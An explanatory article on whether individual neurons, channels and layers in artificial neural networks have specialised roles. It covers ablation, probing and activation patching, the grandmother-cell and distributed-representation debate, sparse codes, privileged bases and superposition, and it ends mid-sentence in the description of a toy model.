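# Whether individual neurons, channels and layers in neural networks have specialised roles

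## Units, layers and what a specialised role would be

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Such networks recognise photographs, play board games and write text. Engineers borrowed the vocabulary from biology, where particular nerve cells and brain regions are said to do particular jobs. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have asked whether the parts of a trained network also specialise, and they still disagree.

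### What a network consists of

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and puts the total through a simple fixed function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and fixed function f, its output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the unit's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and a bias of −1, the total is 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 5, the total falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. Without a bend like the one at zero, a deep stack of units could compute no more than a single row of them, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

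A layer is a set of units that compute in parallel at the same depth of the network. In an image network, the first layer takes pixels as input, the next takes the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of ordinary units. When researchers refer to a neuron in a language model, they nearly always mean a unit in an MLP layer.

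Convolutional networks, common in image recognition and Go programs, also have channels. In each channel, the network applies one learned detector, with the same small set of weights, at every position. On a 19-by-19 Go board, a channel therefore produces a map of 361 numbers, one for each point. Saying that a channel has a specialised role means that its detector detects the same thing everywhere on the board.

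Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block (a small group of layers treated as one step) to its output. If the input is 4 and the block computes 0.5, the next block receives 4.5. If the block were deleted, the next block would still receive 4. Information can therefore pass through many layers unchanged, which makes it harder to say that something happens in a particular layer.

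None of these parts has a role at the outset, because training begins from random weights. A program shows the network an example, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each weight rose or fell slightly (backpropagation). It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. In ordinary training the error measure concerns only the final output, so it doesn't specify that unit 412, for example, should detect snow. The unit's number is also arbitrary, because swapping two units in an ordinary layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. If a unit has a role, it acquired that role during training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

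The role may also belong to a combination of units. For example, a layer of two units might give activations of 3 and 3 for snowy photographs, 3 and 0 for beaches, and 0 and 3 for clouds. Neither unit alone picks out snow, because the first responds just as strongly to beaches and the second to clouds. But the sum of the two activations is 6 for snow and 3 for beaches or clouds, so a cut-off at 5 finds the snow. A fixed weighted combination like this one is called a direction, because the activations of a two-unit layer are points on a plane and the weights (here 1 and 1) pick out a line across it. A single unit is the special case in which the weights are 1 and 0. Snow is a feature (a property of the input that the network represents), and this layer represents it with a direction rather than a single unit.

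On the distributed-representation view, each item is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Supporters of this view therefore expect features generally to be spread across several units. If a network represents more features than it has units, using directions that overlap slightly (superposition), at least some features must be spread in this way.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

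Someone who calls a unit specialised for snow may mean only that it is selective, responding to snow and to little else. They may mean that the network's recognition of snow depends on the unit. Or they may mean that its role is exclusive, so that no other unit does the same job and this unit does nothing else. Exclusivity is by far the strongest claim, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they compare a unit with a specialist. People very often present evidence of selectivity as though it established the other two claims.

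An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a network labels photographs, and one of its units outputs 5.0 on average for snowy scenes and 0.2 for everything else. The unit responds twenty-five times as strongly to snow, so it is clearly selective. The network assigns the label with the highest score, and on a typical snowy photograph the runner-up, "sand", scores 4.

Whether the unit matters depends on the weights that lead out of it. If its weight to the "snow" label is only 0.1, an activation of 5 adds 0.5 to the 6 points the label gets from the rest of the network, for a score of 6.5. Fixing the unit at zero lowers the score to 6, which is still the highest of any label, so the unit hardly affects the network's choice even though it detects snow well.

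Suppose instead that the weight is 0.6 and that two other units respond to snow in the same way. Each of the three contributes 3 points, for a total of 9. Removing any one leaves 6 points, which is enough to beat "sand", but removing two leaves only 3, and the network labels the photograph a beach. An experimenter who removed the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they supply all 9 points.

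Real networks contain groups of this sort. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Setting all six to zero changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Over thousands of prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the six neurons was 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

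They then took 100 prompts, removed nearly all the other neurons from the six layers, and tried every subset of the group. With all six neurons present, the mean divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The neurons differed in how much they could do alone, however. One in layer 14 lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 when it was the only one left, but removing it from the full group had almost no effect because the others compensated. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

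In the strongest case for the snow unit, it alone contributes to the "snow" label, with a weight of 1.2, and the label scores 6. Fixing the unit at zero reduces that score to zero, so recognition of snow depends entirely on this unit. But the unit also outputs 1.0 for white wedding dresses, which are too rare in the test photographs to shift the average of 0.2, and its weight to the "wedding dress" label is 3. On a photograph of a dress, that label scores 5 and "curtain" scores 4. Without the unit, "wedding dress" scores 2 and loses to "curtain". The snow unit is therefore also a wedding-dress unit, and its weak response to dresses matters as much as its strong response to snow.

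A network can also depend on a unit that has little selectivity. Shilov and colleagues had to set aside 17 neurons that they call "always on", each of which ranked among the five most influential in its layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. A large effect on the output is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a unit is specialised.

### Four ways of testing

The oldest method is recording, which means running many inputs through the network and noting when the unit responds. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes two versions, applied to CLIP, a vision system. One collects the images from a dataset that excite a neuron most. The other, feature visualisation, adjusts an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. The paper reports a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character.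 Recording measures only selectivity, and the top images show only the strongest responses, so they would never include the wedding dresses, at 1.0 compared with 5.0 for snow.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons at a time and varied k. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with many neurons, a single unit is enough to read the feature from. If accuracy climbs as k grows, the information is spread across units. In the two-unit layer above, the best one-unit probe would confuse snow with beaches or clouds, but a two-unit probe would not. Probing extends the question of selectivity from units to directions, but it cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. For example, a probe could read snow very accurately from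 the snow unit even though that unit's outgoing weight is only 0.1.

Testing whether a network depends on a unit requires intervening on it. Ablation replaces the unit's output and measures how much the network's performance drops. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes zero, mean, random and resample ablation by what replaces the output, and this choice can determine the result. For example, a unit that outputs about 5 for every input carries almost no information, but setting it to zero may push later units into a range that never occurred in training, and that alone may make performance collapse. Replacing the output with its average would avoid this problem.

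Ablation can also be done in reverse, by keeping a few units and removing the rest. For the "an" group, Shilov and colleagues kept the six neurons and four of the always-on ones, out of 86,016 in those six layers, and the median divergence was only 0.053. Together, the two tests show that the group is necessary and, within those layers, nearly sufficient. The attention layers and the model's other MLP layers were still working, so the ten neurons do not determine the word on their own.

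*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more delicate intervention, activation patching, as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Other names for it include causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, gives a typical case. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". Finally, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

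Patching, like ablation, gives evidence about what the output depends on, but the evidence is narrower because patching leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a place name must follow. If the answer does not change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That is the natural reading, but the three snow units suggest that the patched activation may carry the information and still be outweighed by untouched copies of the old information.

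No single test can show that a unit's role is exclusive. Researchers would have to test the other units, alone and in combination, to show that none does the same job, because removing one unit at a time can mislead. They would also have to test the unit on other tasks to show that it does no other job, and the list of possible tasks has no natural end. In practice, a claim of exclusivity means that researchers looked for exceptions for a limited time and found none.

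### The disagreement in late 2026

For some years, many researchers thought the single neuron was a poor unit for explaining language models because too many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated features. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

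Work in 2026 has reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shilov and colleagues searched for useful groups of neurons across ten million prompts without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. The effect is real but modest, because about nine in ten prompts lack even this partial explanation. The search may well have missed some groups, however.

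Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, where Shilov's co-authors also work, made the boldest claim in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, about 90% of the "neuron poles" in his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job, roughly another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. (A pole is the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output; neurons in recent models can produce either.) For an older model, GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's 307,200 neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is a solid contribution but warns against reading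 it as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%, partly because the models differ.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports his complaint that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata's audit counts a neuron as clean if it has one main job and some small offshoots, which might include the wedding dresses, but such a neuron would fail a test of exclusivity. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since one that recognises pointed objects could play a quite different part when it fires in combination with another.

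## The comparison with the brain and the distributed-representation objection

People compare artificial networks with brains in two ways. Some liken a single unit to a nerve cell that responds to one thing, such as a particular face. Others liken a layer or group of units to a brain region with one function, such as recognising faces in general. Either comparison could hold without the other. For example, a region could specialise in faces even if none of its cells specialised in any one face. The best-known objection, from the 1980s, is to the comparison with single cells and largely doesn't affect the comparison with brain regions.

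### Gnostic neurons and grandmother cells

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed both kinds of specialisation for the brain in 1967. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) recounts his prediction that single "gnostic" neurons would respond to complex things such as faces, hands and emotional expressions, and that neurons of the same kind would sit together in areas he called gnostic fields. He expected that destroying a field would leave a person unable to recognise anything in the corresponding class. His evidence for fields was fairly direct, since monkeys and people with damage to particular areas of the cortex had lost particular kinds of recognition. His case for single neurons was mainly an extrapolation from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific patterns. Konorski supposed that this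 trend continued up to faces.

The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told a class at MIT about a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph or in caricature. The surgeon removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but has no idea who cooked them, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The story combines selectivity, dependence and exclusivity, since the cells respond only to mothers, Portnoy cannot think of his mother without them, and he loses nothing else when they are removed. But the story has 18,000 of these cells, and Gross's definition of a grandmother cell also allows for many identical copies, so losing one or two might make no difference.

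The British vision researcher Horace Barlow gave the single cell a more serious role in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He summed up his "neuron doctrine" in five dogmas, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* quotes in full. According to the fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. According to the fifth, rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its pattern is present. Anyone who reads an activation of 5.0 as strong evidence of snow makes much the same assumption about an artificial unit.

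Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells, however. Gross reports that he thought a single cell could not capture every aspect of a percept, and proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. The name plays on William James's "pontifical" cell, an imagined cell that would house a person's whole consciousness, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. Barlow also claimed that describing the activity of single cells is enough for understanding the nervous system. David Marr, who studied vision as a form of computation, replied that such a description leaves out what the system is computing.

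In the early 1970s, Gross and his colleagues reported cells of the kind Konorski had predicted. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects, and found neurons that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Most face cells are not specific to a single face, though, because even the most selective ones usually respond more weakly to several others. Gross suggests that groups of such cells identify a face together. He thinks monkeys have many more face cells than banana cells because their survival depends on telling one another apart, and faces are all rather alike.

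If grandmother cells exist, losing them should also impair recognition. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) notes that there are no reported cases of people losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence that such cells have no causal role. The evidence is weak because strokes and injuries destroy whole patches of tissue. If thousands of scattered cells each represented the same grandmother, only deliberate surgery, as in Lettvin's story, could remove them all and spare everything else.

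### Meaning in patterns

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the opposing case in *Distributed Representations* (1986). They belonged to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school, which modelled the mind with networks of simple units. They contrasted distributed codes with local (or localist) ones, in which each item has its own unit. In a distributed code, a unit may take part in the patterns for chimpanzees, gorillas and a thousand other things, so it doesn't stand for any one of them.

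This does not make the unit meaningless. Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as representing a "microfeature", a small property that many items share. According to Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Paul Smolensky, another theorist of distributed codes, held that whether anyone can interpret single units is irrelevant to the theory. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can interpret them, so a network full of interpretable units would not contradict it.

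The simplest argument for representing items as patterns is that the same number of units can represent more items. Four units that can each be on or off can represent four items if each item has its own unit, but 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 if each item is a pattern, counting the pattern in which every unit is off. With n units, the totals are n and 2ⁿ, so ten units can represent 10 items or 1,024. The difference matters most when things come in combinations. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether there is a neuron for "big, yellow, Volkswagen" and, if so, whether the brain set it aside in advance or created it on the fly. A pattern code doesn't require such a neuron, because units for size, colour and make can combine.

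A less obvious argument is that units with overlapping zones can indicate position more precisely than units with separate ones. Suppose 100 units have to indicate where a dot lies in a square with sides of length 1. If each unit covers its own small square, the units form a 10-by-10 grid, and a dot moving straight across passes through only 10 distinguishable positions. If each unit instead covers a circular zone of radius 0.1, with the centres scattered at random and the zones overlapping, the dot enters every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of its path on either side, which is about a fifth of them, or 20. The set of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so there are about 40 distinguishable positions. Doubling the radius to 0.2 raises the number to about 80.

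Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. With n units, zones of radius r and a feature that varies in k dimensions, the accuracy a follows the rule

a ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify, doubling the radius therefore multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. The group of units becomes more accurate even though each unit becomes less precise. An experimenter who recorded one unit at a time would see only the imprecision, and might well conclude that the network represents the edge's position poorly.

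Patterns also make it easy to generalise. Suppose that units 1, 2 and 3 are active for chimpanzees, units 1, 2 and 4 for gorillas, and units 4, 5 and 6 for canaries. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network raises the weight from each active unit to "likes onions" by 1. Chimpanzees now score 3, gorillas score 2 and canaries score 0, so the network generalises sensibly to gorillas without any training on them. If it later learns that other apes dislike onions, it can lower the weights from the units that apes share, so that the preference depends on the units peculiar to chimpanzees. In a localist network, changing the weights of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit. The usual remedy is to let activity spread from each unit to its neighbours, but then many units are active for each item, and Hinton and colleagues admit that the two schemes become hard to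 distinguish.

Generalisation is a nuisance when similar items need unrelated responses. The spelling of a short word, for instance, gives little clue to its meaning. Hinton and colleagues chose this case because it seems to favour localist codes most. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a set of w words and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. Each word activates u of these units, and an element of meaning switches on only if all of them support it. A wrong element gets through if every active unit happens to support it on account of some other word. If a proportion p of all words have that element, the chance of this is

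f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

With 20 words per unit, 5 units per word and elements that each occur in 1% of words, f is about 0.00016, even though there are four times as many words as middle units. If each element occurs in 10% of words, f rises to 0.48 and the scheme is useless. Shared units can therefore handle arbitrary pairings if the elements of meaning are rare enough.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network with 20 middle units on the meanings of 20 three-letter words, which it got right 99.9% of the time. After they removed one middle unit, the network made only 140 errors in 10,000 tests. The errors were spread over several words, and in 83 cases the network gave exactly the meaning of another word. If each word had depended on a single unit with no spare copies, removing a unit would have made the network lose one word completely, causing about 500 errors if the tests covered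 all 20 words equally. In another experiment, they added noise to the connections, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. Accuracy also improved on the words they had left out, because every weight had helped to store every word. Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a signature of a distributed code.

### What patterns cost

A pattern code can become ambiguous when two items are present at once. With four units, let 1100 stand for a cat, 0011 for a dog, 1010 for a horse and 0101 for a cow. A cat and a dog together turn on all four units, and so do a horse and a cow. If each animal had its own unit, every pair of animals would turn on a different pair of units. The same ambiguity, known as the binding problem, arises in a network that records the horizontal and vertical positions of dots with separate groups of units. Two dots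 activate two units in each group, and nothing indicates which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

Giving each combination its own unit solves the problem but reduces the resolution. With 100 units, using 50 for each direction distinguishes 50 positions along each side of a square, while using one per combination distinguishes only 10. Coarse coding can fail too, when several dots fall within the same zone. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the distance between the things present at any one time.

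A distributed pattern can also be hard for later units to read. Suppose that a network has one unit for each letter in each position, and that a later unit must fire for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". The later unit adds up the weights of the active letter units and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If "wig" and "leg" both exceed it, their totals add up to more than twice the threshold. "Weg" and "lig" use the same weights between them, so their totals add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. No choice of weights works, even though all four strings have different patterns. Adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem. These units are more specific than letter units but less specific than units for whole words, so what later layers must compute can push a network some way towards specialisation.

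The binding problem also explains why the distributed view accepts specialised regions. If chimpanzees and onions were alternative patterns over the same units, a network could hardly represent a chimpanzee liking an onion. Hinton and colleagues therefore use separate groups of units, or modules, for whoever does the liking and whatever is liked. Any animal or vegetable can appear as a pattern in either module, so each module is specialised for a role rather than an item. Hinton and colleagues expect the brain to have separate modules too, for things as different as mental images and sentence structures. They describe this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The distributed view is thus compatible with comparing a group of units to a brain area, although they designed the modules in their example, and a trained network need not separate into modules so neatly.

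### Cells that respond to one person

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that looked much like Lettvin's. They showed pictures of celebrities and other things to epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One neuron responded to the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name, which suggests that it was tuned to the person rather than to any particular image. Neuroscientists now call these concept cells. A recording session can test only a limited number of stimuli, so it cannot show that a neuron "fires only when the actor Halle Berry comes into view", as Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?* put it.

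In 2008, according to Plaut and McClelland, some of the same researchers estimated that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. That region has about a billion neurons, so about two million would respond to Halle Berry. The researchers also estimated that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 different things, depending on how many things a person can recognise. A neuron that responds to half a per cent of them, for example, would respond to 50 out of 10,000 or 150 out of 30,000.

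A cell like this could easily be mistaken for a grandmother cell. For example, a neuron might respond to Halle Berry and 99 other things, out of 20,000 that the patient knows. If the experimenter shows Halle Berry's picture and 99 others chosen at random, each of the others has about a 0.5% chance of exciting the neuron. The chance that none of them does is about 0.995^99, or 61%, and in that case the neuron would appear to respond only to Halle Berry.

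### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers nevertheless argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that neuroscience supports localist codes. He distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. The interactive activation model, a well-known model of reading, is localist by design, with one unit for each word. Yet the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", because the two words share letters. A recording from that unit would show responses to both words, although the unit codes only for "blue". Bowers argued that a face cell that responds weakly to other faces may likewise code for only one face.

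Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers conflates activity, which recordings measure, with knowledge, which lies in the connections. In the reading model, only the connections of the "time" unit store the fact that t, i, m and e spell a word, and without that unit the model no longer recognises "time" as a word. If this is what Bowers means by coding, he is claiming that knowledge depends on particular units, but all of his evidence consists of selective responses. Plaut and McClelland add that "localist" makes sense only relative to a set of items. The model's letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words.

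The two sides also disagree about the estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things. Bowers thought these might all be images of one person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the underlying analysis found each neuron responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct things. If a neuron responded to only one thing, that thing would have to be at least 0.2% of everything the person could recognise, so the person could recognise at most 500 things. People recognise far more than that. The calculation is convincing if the percentages are right, but they come from a small sample of pictures.

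Their most basic objection is that Bowers never specifies what counts as one thing. The same problem arises in artificial networks, where a unit that responds to fresh snow, slush and ski slopes could have one role or three, depending on how one counts. Without an independent way to decide, it is hard to test whether a unit "responds to one thing".

Bowers has since complained, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that his critics attack a theory nobody holds. He insists that the hypothesis concerns only familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed individual neurons for novel faces or unfamiliar words. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same point about the experiments in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The restriction is fair, and it applies to artificial networks too, because a unit's response to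 images unlike anything in the training data is weak evidence about whether the network has a localist code for what it learned. But the restriction doesn't answer the objection from concept cells, since celebrities are familiar and each cell is still estimated to respond to dozens of things.

### Sparse codes

Much of the evidence from the brain points to a position between the two extremes. In a sparse code, each item activates a small fraction of the units, but still more than one. *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* describes the brain's code for images as increasingly sparse at later stages of processing, with the grandmother cell as the theoretical limit. The arithmetic shows why a sparse code is attractive. With 100 on/off units, the options compare as follows:

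| Code | Active units per item | Available patterns | Average number of units that two different items share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Localist | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million | about 0.25 |
| Dense | 50 | about 10²⁹ | about 25 |

The last column assumes patterns chosen at random. Moving from one active unit to five greatly increases the number of patterns, while very few pairs of items interfere with each other. The dense code has far more patterns still, but any two items share about half their active units, so learning something about one will affect the other unless the network compensates.

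Sparsity does not guarantee that a unit's role makes sense to a human. Plaut and McClelland distinguish the fraction of neurons that an item activates from perplexity, their term for the degree to which a neuron responds to unrelated things. In the rodent hippocampus, for example, a neuron can respond to one location in one environment and to an entirely different location in a very similar one. Such a neuron is rarely active but has no single subject, so it would count as polysemantic in an artificial network.

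### Logic and evidence

Part of the objection to specialised units is mathematical. If a network has more items to represent than it has units, it cannot give each item its own unit. Large, overlapping zones locate a dot more precisely than small, separate ones if the dots are far enough apart. And a neuron that doesn't respond to any of 99 pictures might still respond to others.

But none of this establishes that a given network, or a given brain, uses a distributed code. A layer of four units has 16 patterns available, but if it has only four things to recognise, training might well give each its own unit. Efficiency favours distributed patterns only when units are scarce relative to the features the network represents, and the number of features can't be inferred from the network's size. Plaut and McClelland deny that PDP requires dense codes, since its method is to train networks and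 then see what codes emerge. In their experience, activity is denser when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser in tasks such as recognising words or faces, where similar inputs need different outputs. If they are right, how distributed the code is may vary between networks, and even between parts of one network.

Surviving damage does not show that a network's representations are distributed either, because spare copies of a specialised unit would also let it survive, as the three redundant snow units did. The recovery of words left out of retraining is better evidence, because those words would not recover if each word had wholly separate units.

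### How units differ from brain cells

Even a complete account of how the brain encodes information would not show how an artificial network does. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that in both the visual system and image networks, early stages respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns. They also compare the units of a network's final layer, which respond to particular categories of object, with concept cells. This second similarity is less significant, because designers assign one output unit to each category and train it to respond to that category. Barrett and colleagues also report that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon in the brain, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry substantial task-relevant information. The familiar picture of a brain made up of specialist cells is therefore a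 doubtful standard for judging artificial networks.

Several of the differences are relevant to specialisation. Firing uses energy, which favours keeping most of a brain's neurons quiet, and Barlow's second dogma was that the sensory system uses as few active neurons as possible. An ordinary artificial network has no such constraint unless its designers add a penalty for activity. Brains also have separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells, while an artificial unit can have positive weights to some later units and negative weights to others, and so count as evidence for one label and against another. Plaut and McClelland also mention that artificial units simply add up their inputs and ignore the branching shape of real neurons. If the branches can combine inputs in more complicated ways, a single neuron might be able to make the distinction between words and non-words that the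 unit reading "wig" and "leg" could not. Because a channel in a convolutional network applies the same detector at every position, its closer counterpart in the brain would be a whole population of similarly tuned cells covering the visual field.

One argument for distributed codes depends on how units are connected. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a brain may have trouble finding a spare neuron for a new concept. If each of a million units has random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that any of them connects to all six units in a given set is only about one in a million. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, so this reason for avoiding dedicated units does not apply.

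Other differences seem to matter less. Real neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, whereas artificial units output numbers, but either can carry a localist or a distributed code. Barrett and colleagues observe that backpropagation is biologically implausible, but this concerns how a network learns its code more than which code it learns.

The biggest practical difference between studying artificial networks and studying brains is access. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network on as many inputs as they like, read every weight, and remove and restore any unit or combination of units. Quian Quiroga and colleagues could show their patients only a limited number of pictures, and they could not remove a single cell to test whether a patient still recognised Halle Berry.

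## Why a feature may or may not line up with a single unit

Recording every unit is most useful if single units are a sensible place to look for features. In some parts of a network, they are no better a place to look than any other direction in activation space because of the layer's arithmetic, even before any training.

### Rotating the axes

Suppose a layer of two units has activations of 1 and −1, and a unit in the next layer reads them with weights of 2 and 1. Its total is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. Rotating the layer's activations by 45 degrees turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), and the same rotation turns the weights (2, 1) into (0.71, 2.12). The total is then 1.41 × 0.71 + 0 × 2.12, which is still 1.

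This works for every input and every angle. If a layer computes Wx from its input x, and the next layer reads the result with a matrix V, the outcome is VWx. Replace W with OW and V with VOᵀ, where O is a rotation and Oᵀ is the reverse rotation, and the outcome is

VOᵀOWx = VWx

because the two rotations cancel. The two networks compute the same function, yet their units respond to different things. An experimenter who found a snow unit in one might find nothing of the kind in the other.

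A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A change in the next layer's weights can therefore no longer undo the rotation in general. Only more limited changes still preserve the network's output, such as swapping two units or doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights.

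Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer that applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions. They reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units, because a unit devoted to one feature can apply its nonlinearity to that feature alone, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

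### Where the axes are special

In a convolutional network, the nonlinearity usually acts on each channel separately, so the channels form a privileged basis. The units in a transformer's MLP layers do too. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent its input, have no privileged basis. In principle, the residual stream has none either. This stream is a running total at each position in the text, to which every block of a transformer adds its output. The blocks read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, so changes to their weights could undo a rotation of the whole stream.

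Residual connections add a block's input to its output. This addition alone favours no direction, because rotating both vectors in the same way rotates their sum. It does, however, link the axes of different layers, since the seventh number in the sum is the seventh number of the input plus the seventh number of the output. In the original residual networks for image recognition, a ReLU follows each addition. The ReLU makes the axes special, and the residual connections carry the same axes from block to block.

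The training method can also favour particular axes even when the architecture does not. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error for that weight. If the slopes for two weights are 3 and 4, the weights move along the line through (3, 4), however we draw the axes. Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its slopes. Its first step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the slopes become 5 and 0, Adam instead moves along the old direction (3, 4), so the path of training depends on the axes.

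The choice of optimiser appears to affect whether features line up with single coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why the coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions, even though theory gives them no special status. They ruled out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, points out that rotating a network's parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards does not change the model that stochastic gradient descent produces, but does change the one that Adam produces. Diego Caples, who worked on the follow-up, adds that plain gradient descent does not disfavour aligned features,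 but there are so many other directions that a random start is very unlikely to produce them. He does not explain how Adam causes the alignment, saying only that its separate statistics for each coordinate "somehow" do so.

*Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams* describes these coordinates as a handful of directions with unusual statistical properties. A coordinate can have unusually large values without representing any one feature, so it would be premature to call these coordinates specialists.

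### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition makes features less likely to line up with single units, counteracting the effect of a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks whose features they knew exactly because they had defined them.

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to rebuild it:

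h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and the output uses the same directions to read the features back. Training reduces the loss

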